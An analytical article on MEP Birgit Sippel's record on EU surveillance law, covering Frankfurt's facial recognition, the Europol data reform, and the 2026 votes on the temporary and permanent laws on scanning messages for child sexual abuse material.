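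On paper, this is close to what the negotiators intended. How much it intrudes depends largely on how long an order lasts. As a hypothetical example, if 50,000 people pass the cameras each day and the software wrongly matches one in 10,000, a one-night search for a missing person might produce a few false alerts. A 30-day search for the same person would involve 1.5 million comparisons and produce about 150.

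A judge can prevent that by keeping the order short, but can't easily control the total amount of scanning. Each order may be reasonable on its own, but German police have thousands of open missing-person cases at any time, and if one order follows another, the cameras will scan the district permanently. The Act doesn't limit the number of searches in one place. The exceptions had this weakness from the beginning, and requiring authorisation does little to fix it.

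Opponents of the Frankfurt system brought a legal challenge in 2026. Their best precedent is probably a December 2018 decision of the Federal Constitutional Court on automatic number-plate readers, in a set of cases that included Hesse's. The court held that checking number plates interferes with the rights of every driver whose plate is read, even if there is no match and the device deletes the number at once. The same must be true of scanning faces, which people cannot leave behind. The decision supports Sippel's view that scanning affects everyone, however accurate the software is.

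But it does not support a complete ban. The court accepted that the state may justify such checks if the reason is serious enough and the law sets clear limits. Searching for an abducted child is a serious reason. A challenge on these grounds is more likely to succeed against long or repeated searches than against facial recognition as such.

Frankfurt may not be an exception for long. According to a Bundestag paper, the federal interior ministry drafted far-reaching powers for remote biometric identification in the summer of 2025, and the interior ministers discussed facial recognition in football stadiums. The paper also cites a report that police in Saxony had used the technology in 21 investigations.

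Sippel's party, the SPD, shares responsibility for some of this. It has governed Hesse with the Christian Democrats since January 2024, and the coalition changed the police law that made the Frankfurt system possible. Sippel does not appear to have commented on it.

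## Did Sippel take the same line on Europol and on scanning private messages?

Sippel's line was only partly the same. She wanted to ban police facial recognition in public places, but she mostly proposed limits on Europol's data and the scanning of private messages. She led Parliament's work on a law that lets companies search the messages of people who aren't suspected of anything.

### Europol's data

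Europol, the EU's police agency, collects and analyses data that national forces send it. When police seize a drug gang's server, for example, they may pass on a complete copy, which includes messages from the traffickers' relatives and dentist as well as their own. The Europol Regulation of 2016 allowed the agency to analyse data only about certain groups of people, such as suspects, witnesses, victims and their contacts. The people in each dataset therefore had to be sorted into these groups first, but Europol had not done this for the largest datasets.

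Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, raised the problem in 2019 when she asked the European Data Protection Supervisor for advice. In September 2020 the supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, concluded that Europol had exceeded its mandate by holding more data than it needed and keeping it too long. In January 2022 he gave Europol a year to sort the data it already held and delete any data about people with no established link to crime. He allowed six months for new datasets.

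The order had little time to take effect. Bertuzzi (2022) reports in *EU institutions bolster Europol's mandate for data-crunching activities* that on 1 February 2022 Parliament and the Council agreed on a reform with a new Article 74a, under which Europol could keep the old data. The reform also extended the period for sorting new datasets from six months to three years. The Commission had proposed letting the supervisor rule on whether a dataset was disproportionate or violated fundamental rights, but under the deal Europol makes that assessment and only informs him.

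The reform also allows Europol to develop algorithms with personal data from investigations. A program that finds weapons in photographs has to be trained on thousands of real photographs, and some of the people in them will be victims or bystanders. Europol then uses their data for a purpose unrelated to the case in which police collected it.

Sippel proposed changes to the Europol rules in June 2021, a year before her amendments to the AI Act. Parltrack's *17 Amendments of Birgit SIPPEL related to 2020/0349(COD)* gives the wording. Amendment 322 concerned Article 18, which lists the purposes for which Europol may process personal data. The Commission already wanted research projects to have clear objectives. Sippel made the modest addition that they must have a clear purpose and that the safeguards must cover the duration and scope of the "necessary" processing.

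Amendment 450 went further and would have let Europol use personal data in research only if anonymised data was not enough, and sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or biometrics, only if strictly necessary. Amendment 448 would have required the director to consider whether using personal data was proportionate before approving a project. Europol could still have trained algorithms on people's data.

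Her amendments on large datasets were similar. Amendment 333 would have made Europol permanently delete unsorted data, and the results of any analysis, when the time for checking it expired, but it apparently left the Commission's one-year limit in place. Amendment 356 would have required deletion at the first signs that data was disportionate or had been collected in violation of fundamental rights, though Europol would have judged this. Amendment 436 would have allowed the use of biometric data in operations where it was strictly necessary and proportionate. That is much more permissive than the complete ban she signed a year later, although Europol works with material from investigations, while a street camera captures everyone who walks past.

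Her criticism was harsher than her amendments. At a hearing on the day of the deal, she accused the Commission of "retroactively legalising something that was found unlawful" by the EU's watchdog, according to Bertuzzi's article for the news site Euractiv, which European Business Review reprinted. The Commission's Olivier Onidi told the same hearing that the aim was legal clarity. Sippel had the stronger argument about the old data. Legislators may change a rule they consider too strict, but Article 74a also let Europol keep data it had held in breach of the old rule.

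The largest groups accepted the deal a few hours later. Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green, complained of "a huge gap" between what the coordinators had said that morning and what their negotiators then accepted. Sippel was a coordinator, so either she could not persuade her group's negotiator or she did not try hard enough.

Supporters of the reform had a reasonable case. National forces cannot always see from their own files that a suspect in Spain is calling a number that also appears in a Dutch investigation. Jürgen Ebner, Europol's deputy director, said that police had gathered the data lawfully, that large datasets take time to sort, and that complex investigations often take more than six months. These are good arguments for a longer deadline, but weaker ones for keeping data on people with no link to crime. Wiewiórowski warned that national forces could use Europol as a "clearing house"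 for data their own laws no longer allowed them to hold.

Parliament approved the reform on 4 May 2022 by 480 votes to 143, with 20 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Strengthening Europol's mandate* (2022). The totals do not show how Sippel voted. The final law lets Europol's director propose that a member state investigate a crime with no cross-border element. Sippel's amendment 292 would have deleted the Commission's wording on such requests.

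Sippel's page on Parliament's website lists a later oral question to the Commission, dated 20 March 2026 and entitled "Transfer of European citizens' biometric data to the Trump administration". Walther (2026) reported in *EU weighs giving US data for fewer travel restrictions* that the United States has made a new "Enhanced Border Security Partnership" a condition of visa-free travel, and that the EU is negotiating a framework that could let American authorities search national databases, including police files. The question's title leaves little doubt that Sippel was worried, but it does not show what conditions, if any, would satisfy her.

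### How software searches messages

The dispute over private messages is about software that scans them for child sexual abuse. Such software does one of three jobs, and its error rate varies greatly between them.

The software finds known images by turning each picture into a short code, called a hash, and comparing it with the hashes of images that investigators or hotlines have already confirmed as abuse. Good systems recognise a picture even if someone has resized it. False matches are very rare, and most mistakes come from pictures that should not have been on the list of confirmed images. The method cannot find an image that nobody has catalogued.

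Detecting new images requires a classifier, a program trained on examples to estimate whether a picture shows abuse. It has to assess a person's age and the context, and it can wrongly flag a family's beach photographs or a medical picture. In 2022 the New York Times described a father in San Francisco whom the police cleared after Google closed his account over photographs he had taken of his son for a doctor.

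Grooming is the hardest to detect because the software has to analyse conversations for signs that an adult is winning a child's trust for sexual purposes. Those signs, such as questions about age or requests for secrecy, also appear in many innocent conversations.

Small differences in accuracy matter at this scale. If a service carries a billion pictures a day, a hash system that wrongly flags one picture in a billion will produce about one false alert a day. A classifier that is wrong once in 10,000 pictures will produce 100,000, and somebody will have to look at private pictures to sort them out.

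### The temporary law

The EU's ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications. Since December 2020 it has covered messaging apps and webmail as well as telephone companies, which cast doubt on the legality of scanning that some American companies had done for years. Sippel was the rapporteur for Regulation 2021/1232, which created a temporary exception for providers that wanted to continue. It allowed all three kinds of detection but did not require providers to scan.

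The law required providers to use the least intrusive technology available, assess the risks to privacy and have people oversee the software. A person had to confirm suspected new images or grooming before the provider reported them to the police, and providers could not scan audio calls. Sippel shares the credit for these safeguards as Parliament's chief negotiator, but it is unclear which of them she fought for. She called the result an imperfect but workable temporary solution, and asked for a permanent law with more targeted scanning.

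A year later, she objected to even error-free facial recognition. That is hard to reconcile with this law, because a company that compares every picture with a list of abuse images also searches people whom nobody suspects.

There are respectable reasons for treating the two differently, but they only justify scanning for known abuse images. A match with such an image is evidence of a crime, whereas a match on a station camera only shows the police where someone is. Checking for known images also reveals nothing about the other pictures. And the companies were already scanning, so Parliament had to choose between regulating the practice and ending it. But the 2021 law also permitted software that looks for grooming, which has to analyse what people write to each other.

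### Mandatory detection and encryption

In May 2022 the Commission proposed a permanent law, which opponents call "chat control". It would have let authorities order a service to search for known images, new images and grooming, even if the service used end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone but the sender and the recipient from reading a message. A provider can search such messages only on the user's device, before encryption or after decryption, which is called client-side scanning.

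Parliament's position, settled in November 2023, was to allow detection orders only as a last resort, for a limited time and with a judicial authority's approval. The member states could not agree until Denmark dropped mandatory scanning in autumn 2025 and steered them towards voluntary detection, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*.

Sippel did not lead this file, so the best evidence of her view is what she said about extending the temporary law. She said the extension "must uphold end-to-end encryption", which rules out the Commission's original plan, at least for encrypted services. Her statement leaves open whether she would accept a targeted order against a suspect on an unencrypted service, though Parliament's position, which her 2026 proposals resemble, would allow it.

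### The votes of March 2026

Parliament and the Council had extended the temporary law once, in 2024, until 3 April 2026. In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending it by two more years. Sippel became rapporteur again in January, and her report failed in committee on 2 March by 28 votes to 38, with three abstentions. The European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a regulation* (2026) therefore carries her name but recommends rejecting the extension, although she had voted in favour.

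All 13 Social Democrats voted with Sippel, but most of her other support came, unusually, from conservatives and the far right. The EPP, the Greens and the Left voted against. Presumably the EPP found the text too narrow, and the Greens and the Left found it too broad.

The full Parliament revived the extension on 11 March by 458 votes to 103, with 63 abstentions, but shortened it to 3 August 2027 and attached strict limits. According to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*, providers could search only for known images and for material that a user or an organisation had flagged. They could scan only the messages of people whom a judicial authority had identified as reasonably suspected of a connection with such material, and they could not scan encrypted messages.

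Sippel said she supported the extension as "a temporary, strictly limited instrument". She defended the protection of encryption and the restriction to known and flagged material, but did not mention the requirement of suspicion. Searching everyone's messages is still mass scanning, even if the search is only for known images. The requirement would have limited searches to suspects' messages, which is ordinary police work, and so removed most of the contradiction with her position on facial recognition.

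Talks with the Council collapsed on 16 March. The next day, in a statement published by the European Parliament, Sippel regretted the failure "despite our willingness" to negotiate. She also warned that voluntary scanning "will no longer be possible", Mazzantini (2026) reported for Eunews. On 20 March she tried again to limit detection to known material, this time with the liberal Irena Joveva (Sippel and Joveva, 2026, *Amendment 30*). Parliament rejected the extension altogether on 26 March by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, despite an EPP attempt to reopen the talks, according to Agence Europe's *Despite a last-ditch attempt by EPP group, European Parliament rejects extension*. The law lapsed after 3 April.

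### Objections from both sides

The vote appalled child protection groups. Kerry Smith of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images and has them taken down, called it "a devastating failure" that would force proven tools offline, according to Daily Sabah's *EU lawmakers reject extension of child abuse detection rules*. Sippel's own proposal would have kept the best-proven tool, hash matching, in use, so Smith's criticism is not an argument against it.

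Other child rights groups want a permanent legal basis for detecting every form of abuse, including grooming, and this objection does apply to her. Known images usually record past abuse, but a new image may show a child who is still being abused, and a grooming conversation may be the last chance to prevent abuse. Parliament's March text would have let providers act on such material if someone reported it. That helps when a child or parent complains, but not when abusers exchange new images with each other, because neither will report it.

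Sippel answered that the narrower scope was needed for a framework that "will withstand judicial scrutiny and provide sustainable protection for children", since a broad law would protect nobody if the courts struck it down. This is a sensible argument about risk, but it does not show that the courts would reject a search for new images, and it offers little to the children whom the narrower search would miss. She might have expected the objection. The list of lobby groups and companies that contributed to her draft report includes EDRi, two industry associations, Microsoft, Snapchat and X, but no child protection organisation.

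Privacy campaigners think she conceded too much. Stefan von Raumer, the president of the German Bar Association, argues that mass surveillance without suspicion does not become lawful just because companies do it voluntarily. He would allow searches only for known material, among named suspects and on a judge's order, according to Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. Konstantin Macher of the German group Digitale Gesellschaft points out that the Commission's own assessment of voluntary scanning was inconclusive about whether it is proportionate. Sippel has replied to such critics that the exception is temporary and narrow. Her claim that it is temporary has become less convincing, since Parliament passed a three-year exception in 2021 and providers may now scan until 2028.

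### The return of the temporary law

In late June, when most people thought the extension was dead, Roberta Metsola, Parliament's president and a member of the EPP, persuaded the Council to send it back for a second reading (Rudl, 2026, *Freiwillige Chatkontrolle geht mit Verfahrenstrick durch*). At that stage a text passes unless an absolute majority of all members, currently 360 votes, rejects or amends it, so staying away in effect helps it pass.

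On 9 July, at the last plenary before the summer break, members voted 314 to 276 to reject the law, but it survived because rejection required 360 votes. Majorities also voted to restrict scanning to suspects (322 to 255), exclude unknown images (345 to 237) and exclude grooming (346 to 254), according to EDRi's *The "Chat Control 1.0" saga* (2026), but these proposals also fell short of 360. Only the exclusion of encrypted messages passed. Breyer, who had left Parliament by then, dismissed it as symbolic in *EU Parliament greenlights Chat Control 1.0* (2026), because providers do not scan such messages anyway.

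The Council accepted the amended text on 23 July, and the new law applies from 31 July 2026 to 3 April 2028. Providers can again search for new images and grooming among people who are not under suspicion, which Sippel had tried to prevent in March. Her group had supported her on a limited extension in March, but by July most of it was willing to fast-track a broader one. In an earlier vote on whether to use the fast-track procedure, 80 Social Democrats were in favour and 39 against, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive*.

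### The permanent law

Negotiators have agreed on most of the permanent law but not on scanning. At least nine governments want providers to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming, according to a German diplomatic cable of 18 November summarised in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control negotiations* (2026). Parliament's negotiators insist on limiting scanning to specific users and known material, with prior approval. Their position is close to the text of 11 March.

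The negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out, but Reuter reported on 2 December that the German Bar Association warns the Irish presidency of the Council now wants to remove the explicit protection for them in the rules on voluntary scanning. That could allow client-side scanning. Nearly 600 scientists have urged the EU to abandon scanning without suspicion, according to Breyer's *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026). The Internet Watch Foundation has pressed the Irish government for a deal "without delay", according to O'Keeffe's *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (2026).

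The next trilogue is due on 8 December. If it fails, the temporary law will continue to apply until April 2028, so the governments that want broad scanning have less reason to compromise than Parliament does.
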